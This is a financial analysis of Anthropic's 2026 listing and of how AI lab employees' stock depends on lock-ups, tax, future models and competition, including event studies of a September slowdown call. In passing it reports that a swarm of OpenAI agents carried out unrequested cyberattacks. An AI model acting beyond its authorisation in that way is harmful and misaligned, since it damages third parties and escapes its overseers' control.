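The release after the 2026 results will be much larger. For staff, it covers about 1.1 billion shares, worth $91 billion at the offer price, nearly as much as the whole public offering raised. One engineer can sell a few million dollars of stock without moving the price, but if thousands of colleagues try to sell in the same week, they may all get less than the quoted price. Employees will also find it hard to sell before everyone else sees a slowdown coming.

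### Did early staff sell $25 billion of stock?

Dina reported on 21 November that early staff had sold $25 billion of stock. They cannot have done so in the offering. It raised $93.5 billion, of which Anthropic received $91.6 billion, and the founders' $1.96 billion accounts for the rest. (The $26 billion of stock that Anthropic sold privately to Google, Nvidia and five other companies was also new stock, so none of that money went to staff either.)

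Staff could have sold on the open market, but $25 billion would have been close to the most the rules allowed. At the first day's closing price of $97.17, that is 257 million shares, or 82% of the limit and 30% of all the shares traded that day. Staff could have spread their sales over two days, but nearly everyone with vested stock would have had to sell almost as much as they could.

The most likely explanation is that $25 billion was the amount staff were *allowed* to sell. The 10 November filing gave a limit of 316 million shares and a top price of $78, or $24.6 billion in total. The final share limit, at the offer price, comes to $26.1 billion.

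Nobody outside the company knows how much staff sold, because ordinary employees don't have to report their trades. Anthropic's eight directors and officers do, and Novaknown found that none had reported a sale on the market by 26 November. So $25 billion is best read as a rough upper limit.

### When OpenAI's staff might get a market

OpenAI was still private as of early December 2026. It had filed confidentially for a US listing on 8 June, according to The Straits Times' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI files for IPO after Anthropic* (2026). A confidential filing starts the regulator's review but doesn't commit the company to a listing date.

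Since then, OpenAI's executives have pointed to 2027 for an IPO. Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, told staff in August that the company would list in 2027, or sooner if growth held up (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). In September, Sam Altman, the chief executive, said that it wouldn't rush (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*). Greg Brockman, the president, said in early November that the company expected to be ready for an IPO in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*).

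OpenAI might not list as soon as it is ready, and staff would probably face a lock-up after it did. If it listed in mid-2027 with lock-up terms like Anthropic's, most employees could not sell the bulk of their vested stock until 2028. Until then they depend on tender offers, whose timing and size OpenAI controls, and on private deals with individual buyers.

### How much is still in the employer's stock?

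The table compares the cash employees have received with the stock they have left, to show how far they have spread their wealth. The OpenAI estimate of $85 billion to $213 billion is based on the March valuation, before the August sale, so the table subtracts $7 billion from each end. For Anthropic, the table values the group's 3.15 billion shares at $83 each and assumes that staff took out the full $5 billion before the listing.

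| | Cash received | Stock left | Share still in the employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, low estimate of stock | $16 billion | $78 billion | 83% |
| OpenAI, high estimate of stock | $16 billion | $206 billion | 93% |
| Anthropic, if staff sold all they could at the listing | $31 billion | $235 billion | 88% |
| Anthropic, if they sold nothing at the listing | $5 billion | $261 billion | 98% |

These are pre-tax totals for the whole group, including former staff. They exclude savings from salary, which for most people would be small compared with their stock. Individuals will differ a lot. Someone who joined OpenAI in 2020 and sold as much stock as possible at every opportunity may have tens of millions of dollars outside the company, while someone who joined Anthropic in the spring of 2026 has probably sold nothing.

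Employees who sell their shares may still be exposed to an AI slowdown through what they buy with the money. A broad fund of US shares holds much of its money in Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet and other companies whose share prices depend on AI spending. The price of a house in San Francisco depends partly on what AI companies pay their staff. Selling removes the risk that their own lab falls behind its rivals, but less of the risk that the whole industry slows down.

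### Tax, hedges and loans

Tax gives some employees a reason to keep stock they could sell. Suppose an early employee exercised options years ago, when the shares were worth almost nothing, and now has $1 million of stock. If they sold, a high earner in California would pay about 37% of the gain in federal and state tax, leaving about $630,000 to spread across other companies. Waiting mostly postpones the tax, but people dislike paying early, and US law cancels the income tax on the gain if they hold the shares until they die.

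RSUs give employees no such reason to wait. Employees owe the tax when the company delivers the shares, so selling that same day adds almost no tax. Unless a lock-up prevents a sale, an employee who keeps the shares is in effect choosing to buy the company's stock with their pay.

Lock-up agreements usually forbid employees from hedging as well as selling. Hedging means making another investment that gains when the stock falls. The simplest hedge is a put option, the right to sell a share at a fixed price. Someone with a put at $80 loses nothing more if the share price falls below $80. Many listed companies ban their staff from trading options on company stock even after the lock-up ends. *Shares eligible for future sale*, the law firm Cooley's template for that section of a prospectus, makes sales subject to the company's insider trading policy as well as to the lock-up. Such policies usually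 bar staff from trading for several weeks before each set of results.

An employee might instead bet against other AI companies, since AI companies tend to lose value together, but this is a clumsy hedge. A person with $10 million of locked stock and $500,000 in savings can't safely bet $10 million against Nvidia, because the broker will demand more cash if Nvidia's stock rises. The lab could also lose value because of its own problems while Nvidia did well.

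Borrowing against stock gives an employee money to spend but usually doesn't reduce their exposure to the stock's price. If someone with $10 million of stock borrows $3 million against it to buy a house and the stock then halves, they lose $5 million, just as they would have without the loan, and they still owe the $3 million. Their exposure falls only if the lender agrees to take only the stock when the borrower can't repay. Lenders charge heavily for that, and the company may have to consent.

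None of this helps with unvested awards, which employees can't sell or borrow against. When Anthropic listed, all of its RSUs were unvested.

### What the stock is worth to someone who can't sell it

Stock that makes up most of a person's wealth is worth less to them than its market price. An investor with shares in 500 companies loses little if one fails, so the market price isn't discounted for that risk. An employee with everything in one company bears the full risk without being compensated for it.

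Lisa Meulbroek (2001), in *The Efficiency of Equity-Linked Compensation*, estimated this discount by calculating how much cheaper company stock would have to be to offer the same expected return as a diversified portfolio that is just as volatile. For managers with all their wealth in the firm, options were worth about 70% of their market value at a typical New York Stock Exchange company and 53% at fast-growing internet firms, which are closer to today's AI labs.

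Brian Hall and Kevin Murphy (2002), in *Stock Options for Undiversified Executives*, took a different route. They looked for the amount of cash that would make an executive exactly as well off as the award. If w is the person's other wealth, X is what the stock will turn out to be worth and U is the satisfaction they get from a given level of wealth, the private value C solves

U(w + C) = average of U(w + X)

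Each extra dollar adds less to people's utility (U) as they get richer, so losing $1 million hurts more than gaining $1 million helps. Hall and Murphy found that the guaranteed cash employees would accept in place of their equity (C) falls further below the equity's market value when they are more averse to risk or have more of their wealth in the company.

Suppose an employee has $1 million in savings and $10 million of locked stock that will be worth either $16 million or $4 million, with equal probability. The employee will then have either $17 million or $5 million in total. Under the utility function U(W) = −1/W, one of the standard forms, the average of −1/17 and −1/5 is −0.129, the same utility as having $7.7 million for certain. Subtracting the savings, the stock is worth $6.7 million to the employee, a third less than its market value.

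This gives an idea of how optimistic someone must be to refuse a tender offer. If the employee could sell the whole stake for $10 million and said no, they would have to expect it to be worth about $15 million on average, half as much again as the market price. (This ignores tax and the chance to sell only part.)

Now suppose that lawmakers announce a pause in AI development and the share price halves.

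| | Good outcome | Bad outcome | Market value | Private value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the news | $16 million | $4 million | $10 million | $6.7 million |
| After the news | $8 million | $2 million | $5 million | $3.5 million |

The discount does not absorb any of the loss, even though the private value falls by only $3.2 million while the market value falls by $5 million. When the lock-up ends, the employee will sell at the market price and will have $8 million less in the good outcome and $2 million less in the bad one, or $5 million less on average. The private and market values fall by almost the same percentage, 48% and 50%. The $2 million loss matters most to this employee because it comes in the outcome where they were poorer to begin with, leaving them with $3 million in total instead of $5 million.

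## How much of a lab's value rests on being ahead and on AI not yet built?

Most of what investors pay for Anthropic is for AI that doesn't exist yet. At the $83 offer price, the company was worth about $1.5 trillion. Its current profits would justify only about 6% of that, and cash accounts for about another 17%. Anthropic could make much more from its existing models if it stopped training new ones, but even on generous assumptions, two-thirds of the price depends on future models. For an employee with $10 million of stock, which is close to the median, about $6.7 million depends on those future models.

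The share of a lab's value that rests on being ahead is less clear. Anthropic's value rose more than fivefold between September 2025 and May 2026. Part of the rise came from investors valuing AI labs more highly in general, and a somewhat smaller part from Anthropic gaining ground on OpenAI.

### What today's profits are worth

Anthropic's revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*), and its adjusted operating margin was 15% (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). This margin is the share of revenue left after operating costs, not counting stock-based pay and some charitable charges. It implies an adjusted profit of about $2.5 billion for the quarter, or $10.2 billion a year.

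An investor who wants a 12% return would pay $100 for $12 a year that continues forever. By the same arithmetic, a business that earns $10.2 billion a year and never grows is worth $10.2 billion divided by 0.12, or $85 billion. That is 5.6% of $1.5 trillion. (The 12% is also the rate in Rolfes (2026), in *Anthropic*, a valuation note for the data firm PitchBook.)

Earlier press figures gave a lower result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, cites Bloomberg's figures of $16.8 billion in revenue and an 11% margin. Those imply an annual profit of $7.4 billion, worth $62 billion, or 4% of the price.

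The $85 billion figure is too high in one respect, because it leaves out stock-based pay, which is a real cost to shareholders. Without any adjustments, Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million. Excluding only the $2.0 billion charge for matching employees' donations gives a profit of about $1.4 billion, which suggests that stock-based pay was about $1.1 billion. Counting that pay as a cost would lower the value of current profits to $48 billion.

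In another respect, the figure undervalues Anthropic's current business. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion in the quarter on computing power rented at short notice, which costs much more than the same power under multi-year contracts. If long contracts had halved that spending, profits would have been twice as high and worth about $168 billion, or 11% of the price.

### What if Anthropic stopped training?

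A bigger objection is that training costs reduce current profits. A lab pays to train its next model with revenue from its current ones, so it can look barely profitable even if each existing model earns a lot. On this view, one should value the existing models as if the company had stopped building new ones.

Anthropic spent $0.71 on computing for each dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2026 and expected to spend $0.56 in the second, according to Rolfes. Suppose the figure was still $0.56 in the third quarter and half of it went on training and research. Ending that work would then save about $4.7 billion a quarter, close to what Anthropic spent on short-term computing. With some savings on researchers' pay as well, the profit margin would rise from 15% to about 45%, and annual profit would rise to $30.5 billion. The assumption that half went on training and research is a guess, since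 some spending that looks like research also keeps existing products working.

If no customer ever left, those profits would be worth $254 billion, or 17% of the price. But customers would leave if rivals kept improving their models. If the first year's profit is π, profits then shrink by a fraction d each year, and investors want a return of r, the business is worth

π / (r + d)

With π at $30.5 billion and r at 12%, the results are as follows.

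| Yearly fall in profits | Value of existing models | Share of $1.5 trillion | Part of a $10 million holding |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $254 billion | 17% | $1.7 million |
| 10% | $139 billion | 9% | $920,000 |
| 25% | $82 billion | 5% | $550,000 |
| 50% | $49 billion | 3% | $330,000 |
| 75% | $35 billion | 2% | $230,000 |

With profits falling by a quarter each year, the existing models are worth about the same as the first estimate of $85 billion, because the money saved on training roughly makes up for the lost customers.

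Rolfes estimates that a lead on performance tests has a half-life of six to twelve months. If profits shrank at the same rate, they would fall by 50% to 75% a year. But Rolfes argues that customers find it harder to leave than this suggests, because they have built Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into the systems they use to test and release software.

The prospectus is less reassuring, partly because Anthropic's customers can cut their usage fairly quickly (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). Rijo reports that the company's net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. This is a sign of very strong demand, but most of the spending is less than a year old, so nobody has seen how loyal these customers are when a competitor has a clearly better model.

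Existing models could also keep gaining customers for a while, since many companies are still working out how to use AI and could use today's models more. If profits doubled in the second year and then fell by 25% a year, the existing models would be worth about $175 billion, or 12% of the price, which is still below the 17% in the top row.

### Cash, and what remains

Anthropic also has about $249 billion on hand, almost three times the value of its current profits. It had $131 billion before the listing, by Mowshowitz's count, and raised about $118 billion more through the offering and the private sale of stock.

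| Part of the price | Value | Share of $1.5 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | $249 billion | 17% |
| Existing models, with profits steady or falling 25% a year | $82 billion to $254 billion | 5% to 17% |
| Everything else | $1.0 trillion to $1.2 trillion | 67% to 78% |

"Everything else" is the frontier-dependent value, which is what investors pay for models not yet built. This share would be higher if a company that stopped training could not keep its cash. Anthropic has promised suppliers about $895 billion, mostly for computing, and if keeping those promises used up its cash, the share would be between 83% and 95%.

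Anthropic's first morning of trading showed how little its share price depends on current business. *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the first trade, at $111.50, briefly put the company above $2 trillion. Its sales had not changed overnight, but its value had risen by $500 billion, about six times the value of all current profits.

A rougher calculation for OpenAI gives a similar split. Rolfes puts its revenue in mid-2026 at between $25 billion and $33 billion a year, against a valuation of $852 billion. If OpenAI stopped training and kept 45% of the higher figure as profit, its existing models would be worth $124 billion (15% of the valuation) if profits held steady, and $40 billion (5%) if profits fell by 25% a year. The 45% margin is probably too high, because OpenAI has many users who pay nothing.

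### Working backwards from the price

Another way to see what investors are paying for is to ask what Anthropic would have to become. Someone who buys at $83 and wants 12% a year for five years needs the company to be worth 1.12⁵ times as much in late 2031. That is 1.76 times $1.5 trillion, or $2.65 trillion. (Anthropic pays no dividends, and the calculation ignores new shares issued to staff, which would raise the target.)

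The value in 2031 will be revenue, times the share of revenue kept as profit after tax, times the number of dollars investors then pay per dollar of profit. If P is today's value, m the profit margin and M the multiple, the revenue needed is

P × 1.12⁵ / (m × M)

A margin of 25% and a multiple of 25 give $424 billion. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $67.8 billion at an annual rate, so it would have to grow by 44% a year. The next table changes one or two inputs at a time, and its last column is a judgement. Transformative AI here means AI that changes the economy about as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

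| Assumptions | Revenue needed in 2031 | Growth per year | Needs transformative AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% margin, multiple of 25, 12% return | $424 billion | 44% | No |
| Margin of 15% | $707 billion | 60% | Perhaps |
| Margin of 35% | $303 billion | 35% | No |
| Multiple of 11 | $964 billion | 70% | Probably |
| Multiple of 40 | $265 billion | 31% | No, but see below |
| Return of 8% | $354 billion | 39% | No |
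| Return of 20% | $599 billion | 55% | Perhaps |
| Share price of $111.50 | $570 billion | 53% | Perhaps |
| Margin of 15% and multiple of 11 | $1.6 trillion | 88% | Almost certainly |
| Margin of 35% and multiple of 40 | $189 billion | 23% | No, but see below |

The first row requires a very successful technology company. Apple's revenue in its 2025 financial year was about $416 billion. Growth of 44% a year for five years would be extraordinary at this size, though Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that labs use, has already grown faster during the AI boom. Its annual revenue rose from $27 billion to $130 billion in the two years to January 2025.

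Revenue of $424 billion is less than half a percent of the world's output. Even if customers gained five times what they paid, the benefit would be around 2% of world output. The economy would be richer but still quite recognisable. By contrast, revenue of $1.6 trillion would be more than twice that of either Walmart or Amazon, and it is hard to see customers paying one lab that much unless AI were doing a large part of all office work.

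The multiple matters most, and its optimism is easy to overlook. A buyer in 2031 who also wants 12% a year will pay 25 times profits only if those profits keep growing quickly. In the simplest formula, where a company pays out all its profit, the multiple is 1 / (r − g), where r is the buyer's required return and g is the growth rate. At a 12% return, a multiple of 25 needs growth of 8% a year forever, which would eventually make the company larger than the economy. So investors in 2031 must either accept a lower return or expect many more years of fast growth. A multiple of 40 requires an even lower return or even more growth. The figures in these rows therefore still depend on future AI, with some of that dependence moved to after 2031.

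Rolfes's valuation is stricter, assuming growth of only 3% a year after 2030, which comes to a multiple of about 11. On that basis, Rolfes found in June that the $965 billion valuation already required $345 billion to $450 billion of revenue in 2030, and that no software company had sustained the growth this would take at that scale.

| Rolfes's scenario | Revenue in 2030 | Share of revenue left as free cash | Value in June 2026 |
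|---|---|---|---|
| Bear | $150 billion to $200 billion | 15% to 20% | $180 billion to $290 billion |
| Base | $250 billion to $350 billion | 30% to 35% | $550 billion to $875 billion |
| Bull | $400 billion to $500 billion | 40% to 45% | $1.15 trillion to $1.65 trillion |

The offer price is near the top of the bull range, and the opening price of $111.50, which valued the company at about $2 trillion, was well above it. Growth in Anthropic's sales easily justifies some of the increase since June. Rolfes wrote that annual revenue above $65 billion at the listing would be a reason to be more positive about the stock, and the third-quarter figure meets that condition. But revenue has to grow much more than this to get from the base case to $2 trillion. The calculation does assume that fast growth ends in 2030, which Rolfes calls conservative.

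### One likely future or an average of several?

A share price can reflect an average over several possible futures. Suppose investors think there is a 90% chance that Anthropic is worth $712 billion, the middle of Rolfes's base range, and a 10% chance that it builds transformative AI and keeps much of the profit. For the average to be $1.5 trillion, the transformative outcome would have to be worth about $8.6 trillion in today's money. That outcome would then account for 57% of the share price, even though investors thought it unlikely.

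Other investors might give transformative AI no chance and pay the same $83 because they expect revenue of $424 billion and a high multiple in 2031. If something ruled out transformative AI, the first group would cut its valuation by 53%, to $712 billion, while the second group wouldn't change its valuation. We can't tell from the share price which group set it.

Bond markets offer a separate clue. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now, so lenders should demand higher interest. In the standard formula, the interest rate after inflation is

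ρ + γ × g

where ρ is people's impatience, g is the expected growth of their spending, and γ is how quickly extra money loses its value to them as they get richer. With ρ at 1% and γ at 1, growth of 2% a year gives an interest rate of 3%, while growth of 10% gives 11%. A serious fear of human extinction should also raise rates, because people who doubt they have a future will save less for it.

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi examined how US bond yields moved around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. Yields on long-term government and corporate bonds typically fell by economically large amounts after a release and stayed lower for weeks. In their model, a fall means that investors either came to expect less growth or thought extreme outcomes, whether abundance or extinction, had become less likely.

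That is evidence against the idea that each new model made bond investors expect explosive economic growth. It isn't strong evidence about Anthropic's share price in late 2026, because the study covers few releases, bond yields respond to other news in the same weeks, and AI has advanced a long way since 2024. Yields could also fall after a release just because the model was less impressive than investors had expected.

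Stock prices and bond yields may be more consistent than they appear. Anthropic could have revenue of $424 billion without visibly affecting world growth, so investors could reasonably pay $83 a share and still lend to the US government for thirty years at ordinary rates. A stock price that required $1.6 trillion of revenue would be harder to reconcile with the bond yields.

Some people doubt that the stock market is consistent enough for this kind of reasoning. Albergotti (2026), in *Wall Street still doesn't understand AI*, calls the market's view of AI completely irrational. In February, software stocks plummeted after Anthropic released plugins for lawyers and other professions, as if AI was about to replace whole industries. Yet Amazon's shares fell the same week when it announced $200 billion of spending, mostly on data centres, as if AI was not useful enough to justify them.

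The two reactions are compatible, though. AI could take customers from software companies while competition between AI suppliers keeps data centres from earning much. Albergotti's article also cites the economist Dean Baker's argument that the largest technology companies' share prices make sense only if the economy grows far faster than most people predict, or if everyone else earns lower profits. The fall in software stocks fits the second possibility, which doesn't require transformative AI either.

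### How much depends on being ahead of OpenAI?

If two labs divide a market, either one can lose value because its share of their combined value falls or because the combined value itself falls. The valuation histories of Anthropic and OpenAI help separate these two causes.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | $183 billion (September) | $500 billion (October) |
| Early 2026 | $380 billion (February) | $852 billion (March) |
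| May 2026 | $965 billion | No new round |
| July 2026, secondary market | $1.2 trillion | $908 billion |
| Late 2026 | $1.5 trillion (offer price) | $1.25 trillion (target, not yet a price) |

Between autumn 2025 and spring 2026, the combined value of OpenAI and Anthropic rose 2.7-fold, from $683 billion to $1.82 trillion, and Anthropic's share of it roughly doubled, from 27% to 53%. Multiplied together, these two changes give the 5.3-fold rise in Anthropic's value. The general rise in the value of AI labs contributed somewhat more to it than Anthropic's gain on OpenAI.

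OpenAI's value rose by 70% even as its share fell from 73% to 47%. If it had kept its share, it would have been worth about $1.33 trillion instead of $852 billion. Falling behind in relative terms therefore cost its owners, including its staff, roughly a third of what they would otherwise have had. They still became much richer. (This takes the total as given. If Anthropic's success was what persuaded investors that AI labs were valuable, it may have helped OpenAI as well.)

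Since then, the two companies' values have moved together. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) reports that OpenAI has reduced its target valuation for a funding round to $1.25 trillion. If it raises money at that valuation, its value will have risen by 47% since March. Anthropic's value rose by 56% between May and its listing, so its share of the two companies' combined value would have gone only from 53% to 55%.

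The July prices are the weakest evidence in the table. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic hits a $1.2T valuation, overtaking OpenAI*, reports that almost nobody was selling Anthropic's shares and that this shortage by itself pushed up the price. The prices may therefore reflect the eagerness of a few buyers more than how the labs compared.

Much of Anthropic's gain on OpenAI came from sales to customers won by better products. Its run-rate revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, rose from $14 billion in February 2026 to $47 billion in late May, according to Rolfes. Revenue therefore grew 3.4-fold while the valuation grew 2.5-fold. Investors paid 27 times revenue in February and about 20 times in May, so growing excitement about the distant future can't alone explain the higher valuation. They also paid at least 26 times revenue for OpenAI, by Rolfes's figures, which makes it hard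 to argue that they paid a special premium for Anthropic being ahead.

### What a few weak months cost

Anthropic's revenue growth slowed to 47% in the third quarter of 2026, from 144% in the quarter before, a small example of what can happen when a lab slips. Mowshowitz thinks its models had compared poorly with rivals' for a while, since users disliked several versions of Claude Opus while OpenAI's Astra was impressive, though demand may also be seasonal. Nolan writes that price cuts on new models and contract discounts, possibly made because competitors were cutting their prices, reduced revenue by about $600 million compared with the second quarter.

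When the quarterly revenue figure came out, the estimate of Anthropic's value on prediction markets, where people bet on future events, fell by about 4%, according to Mowshowitz. On a $1.5 trillion company, that is $60 billion, nearly as much as the current profits are worth. The employees' awards would account for about $9 billion of the drop.

The 4% understates how much value the company lost by slipping, because traders had seen the problems with the models and marked the company down before the figures arrived. In early September, bettors on the prediction market Polymarket put the chance of a first-day value of $2 trillion or more at about 60%, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026). The offer price in November valued the company at $1.5 trillion, a quarter less. Weaker models don't explain the whole $500 billion difference, since technology stocks also fell that autumn and prominent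 people called for a slowdown in AI. The effect of losing some ground is probably between 4% and 25%.

Losing the lead for good would cost much more. Rolfes's bear case describes a company that keeps growing but whose gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, stays below 35%. That could easily happen to a lab whose models are no better than several cheaper ones. Rolfes values the company in this case at $180 billion to $290 billion, which is 81% to 88% below the offer price. But a price war between equally good labs could also keep margins that low, so a low margin doesn't prove that a lab has fallen behind.

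### Do rivals gain from each other's losses?

Customers who leave Anthropic mostly go to another lab, so other labs tend to gain when it loses business. But labs can also do well or badly together. News that customers will pay a lot for AI, or that models are cheap to run, raises the expected value of every lab.

Rolfes gives an example of how a rival's financial results could raise or lower a lab's valuation. If Anthropic has a gross margin of 44% and OpenAI reports 25%, investors might decide that Anthropic is the better business and pay more for it. Or they might decide that 25% is closer to normal for the industry and that Anthropic's margin will eventually fall too.

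Some AI companies gain financially when a rival does well. The largest case is Google's stake in Anthropic. SpaceX, xAI's parent, rents computers to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year, while Rolfes estimates xAI's revenue at $3.2 billion a year. An engineer at xAI may want Grok to beat Claude, but on that estimate SpaceX would lose more revenue if Anthropic stopped renting than if xAI lost every customer.

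The value of an employee's stock therefore depends partly on how their own lab does and partly on how the whole industry does. Based on the figures for autumn 2025 to spring 2026, the industry part appears to have been larger for Anthropic, even though its position relative to OpenAI changed unusually fast in that period. The industry part has been larger still in calmer periods, such as the months since May.

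### Using AI to build better AI

Anthropic's success depends in large part on developing the best frontier models, according to Mills's account of its prospectus. In the filing, Anthropic warns that its models "write a large and growing share of our code and increasingly perform our research", as quoted in Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Rolfes reports that Claude is involved in more than 80% of the code Anthropic adds to its products, and that the company's engineers produce eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024.

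As Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, Anthropic tells investors that its core business plan is "closing the loop" and that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. Closing the loop, usually called recursive self-improvement, means that AI systems improve their successors with less and less human help.

Companies have a legal reason to list everything that could go wrong, since investors can sue over risks they weren't told about. So a warning that Anthropic might fall behind is weaker evidence than a plan to spend money on staying ahead. But Rijo quotes one unusually specific statement from the November amendment, which says Anthropic "may imminently meet" its definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. That definition comes from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for what safeguards it needs as its models become more capable.

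Automated research could make a lead more valuable. Suppose one lab is six months ahead of another and both work at the same speed. The lead stays at six months, and the second lab can sell a similar model half a year later. Now suppose better models let the leader work at twice the old speed and the follower at one and a half times. In a year, the leader does what would have been 24 months of work at the old speed and the follower does 18, so the gap doubles from six months of work to twelve. If this continued, the leader could charge high prices for a long time, and a delay that let a rival overtake it would be very expensive.

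The leading lab might not stay ahead. Rivals can learn from published research and hire each other's staff, and a follower could use AI to copy what the leader has found. Automated research may also run short of computing power, which a lab has to buy however good its model is. Rolfes puts the half-life of a lead on performance tests at six to twelve months, which suggests that followers have so far caught up quickly.

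If leads grow, a lab's value depends heavily on its position, and falling slightly behind in the next year or two could cost employees most of their wealth. If followers keep catching up, position matters less, and even the leader gains less, because competition will pass more of the gains from better AI to customers. A share price of $83 is then hard to justify unless the market shared by all the labs is very large.

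Rijo writes that meeting the policy's definition would also trigger extra safety rules. The faster research that many investors are paying for could therefore oblige Anthropic to take more precautions. Mills notes the company's warning that its models' capabilities may advance faster than it can develop and test safety measures for them.

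## How have prices moved when a slowdown looked likelier?

When the heads of the leading AI companies called for slower progress in September 2026, chip makers' shares fell almost 6% in a day, but the Nasdaq fell only about half a percent and Alphabet's shares rose. When Anthropic announced in November that it was delaying its next model, its stock rose 16%. Neither episode shows that a real slowdown would cost lab employees little. Investors had good reason in September to doubt that a slowdown would happen, and several other news stories came out around the time Anthropic's stock rose in November.

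### How an event study works

An event study estimates how far a piece of news moved a price. It starts with the price's move on the day and subtracts the move that the wider market would lead an analyst to expect. If R is the share's move, M is the market's, and β (beta) is how many times as much as the market the share usually moves, the part left for the news to explain is

R − β × M

Suppose the Nasdaq falls 1% and a stock with a β of 1.5 falls 4%. The market's fall explains 1.5 percentage points of the stock's drop, so the news may explain the other 2.5.

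The news may also have lowered the price by less, or not at all, because other events can move the price on the same day. Some stocks jump around for no obvious reason, so a 2.5% fall is much stronger evidence of an effect for a stock that usually moves 1% a day than for one that usually moves 8%. News that investors already expected won't move the price, however important it is. And if the news hurts the whole market, subtracting the market's fall removes part of the effect being measured. This is a particular problem for AI, because AI companies and their suppliers make up so much of the Nasdaq.

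### The September call for a slowdown

On Saturday 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay arguing that companies must improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development that summer, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for. He proposed first putting outside evaluators inside every frontier lab, which Anthropic promised to do whatever its rivals did. Companies in democratic countries would then coordinate with each other, and coordination with governments such as China's would come last. He added that "pacing" didn't mean halting training, and that progress would still seem fast.

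Rivals quickly agreed (Gibson 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*). Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to admit evaluators too, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of SpaceX also backed the call. President Trump did not back it. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president (Sunil 2026, *AI stocks fall after CEOs unite behind calls for slowdown*).

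The Nasdaq fell 1% on Monday, according to CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* (2026), but had recovered almost half of that by the close. The table gives closing prices from 정 (2026), in *뉴욕증시, 반도체주 급락...'AI 개발 속도조절론' 영향*, and China Daily's *US stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026). The last column subtracts the Nasdaq's move, which assumes a β of 1.

| | Move on 14 September | Relative to the Nasdaq |
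|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq Composite | −0.56% | |
| Philadelphia Semiconductor Index (chip makers) | −5.86% | −5.3 points |
| Nvidia | −3.36% | −2.8 points |
| Intel | −5.59% | −5.0 points |
| Marvell | −7.32% | −6.8 points |
| Technology companies in the S&P 500 | −1.67% | −1.1 points |
| Communication services companies in the S&P 500 | +2.79% | +3.4 points |

The companies that buy the chips did much better. During the morning, Alphabet rose almost 2%, Microsoft 1.6% and Meta about 1.4%, while Amazon fell about 1.6% (Roytburg 2026, *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here*). The communication services group, which includes Alphabet and Meta, closed strongly, which suggests their gains lasted.

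Oil and interest rates also worried investors that day. Oil had passed $108 a barrel in the morning, the interest rate on ten-year US government bonds touched 5% for the first time since 2023, and traders put the chance of a Federal Reserve rate rise that week at about 92%. trend.at's *US-Börsen schließen mit eingedämmten Verlusten* (2026) credits the afternoon recovery partly to falling oil prices, which suggests oil had caused some of the morning's fall.

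But oil and interest rates can't easily explain why chip makers fell while their largest customers rose. Higher interest rates would normally hurt both, whereas a slowdown in AI development could plausibly hurt Nvidia and help Microsoft. So the AI news probably moved chip shares, though it may not account for the whole 5.3 points. *Musk And Altman Back Amodei's AI Slowdown Call* (Scott, 2026) describes the day as the chip index's worst since July, so chip shares had had a day at least as bad only two months earlier.

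### What happened to Anthropic and OpenAI?

Neither lab had listed shares in September, so nobody can run the same calculation on their employees' stock. The nearest substitute for OpenAI is SoftBank, a Japanese company that is one of OpenAI's biggest investors. SoftBank's shares fell 10.7%, more than any chip maker's in the table.

SoftBank is an imperfect substitute, however. In an interview on the same Saturday as Amodei's essay, Altman ruled out listing OpenAI in 2026. Investors who had expected to sell OpenAI shares within months now had to wait, and that news alone would probably have lowered SoftBank's share price. SoftBank also borrows heavily, which magnifies the effect of any change in the value of its investments.

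Before Anthropic listed, traders could bet on its value using perpetual futures, contracts that track a price and have no end date. *Pre-IPO Perpetuals Pass Anthropic Test* (Basar, 2026) describes them as a real-time, round-the-clock indication of demand for a company's shares. If Anthropic contracts were already trading by mid-September, their price over that weekend would be the most direct evidence available, because it would cover the hours just after the essay appeared and before the oil market opened. Roytburg, Sunil and Scott's accounts of Monday's trading cover only listed companies.

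Without such a price, the range of possibilities is wide. A $10 million holding in Anthropic would have lost about $590,000 if the stock had moved like the chip index, or gained almost $200,000 if it had moved like Alphabet's.

We can learn little about Anthropic's value from Alphabet's gain, because Google's stake in the lab makes up less than a tenth of Alphabet's value. If investors had privately cut their estimate of Anthropic's value by 10%, Alphabet would have lost less than 1%, which a small gain in its other businesses could easily have offset.

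### Probability times cost

Even a perfect measurement of the September fall would not reveal what a slowdown costs. Suppose a share will be worth $100 if no slowdown comes and $50 if one does. If investors put the chance of a slowdown at 5%, they will pay

0.95 × $100 + 0.05 × $50 = $97.50

If news then raises the chance to 15%, the price falls 5.1% to $92.50, although the slowdown itself would halve the share's value. Most of the loss comes later, if the slowdown happens and the price falls from $92.50 to $50. If governments and companies rule out a slowdown instead, the price recovers to $100.

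In general, if a slowdown would remove a fraction L of the share's value and news raises its probability by Δp, the price falls by roughly

Δp × L

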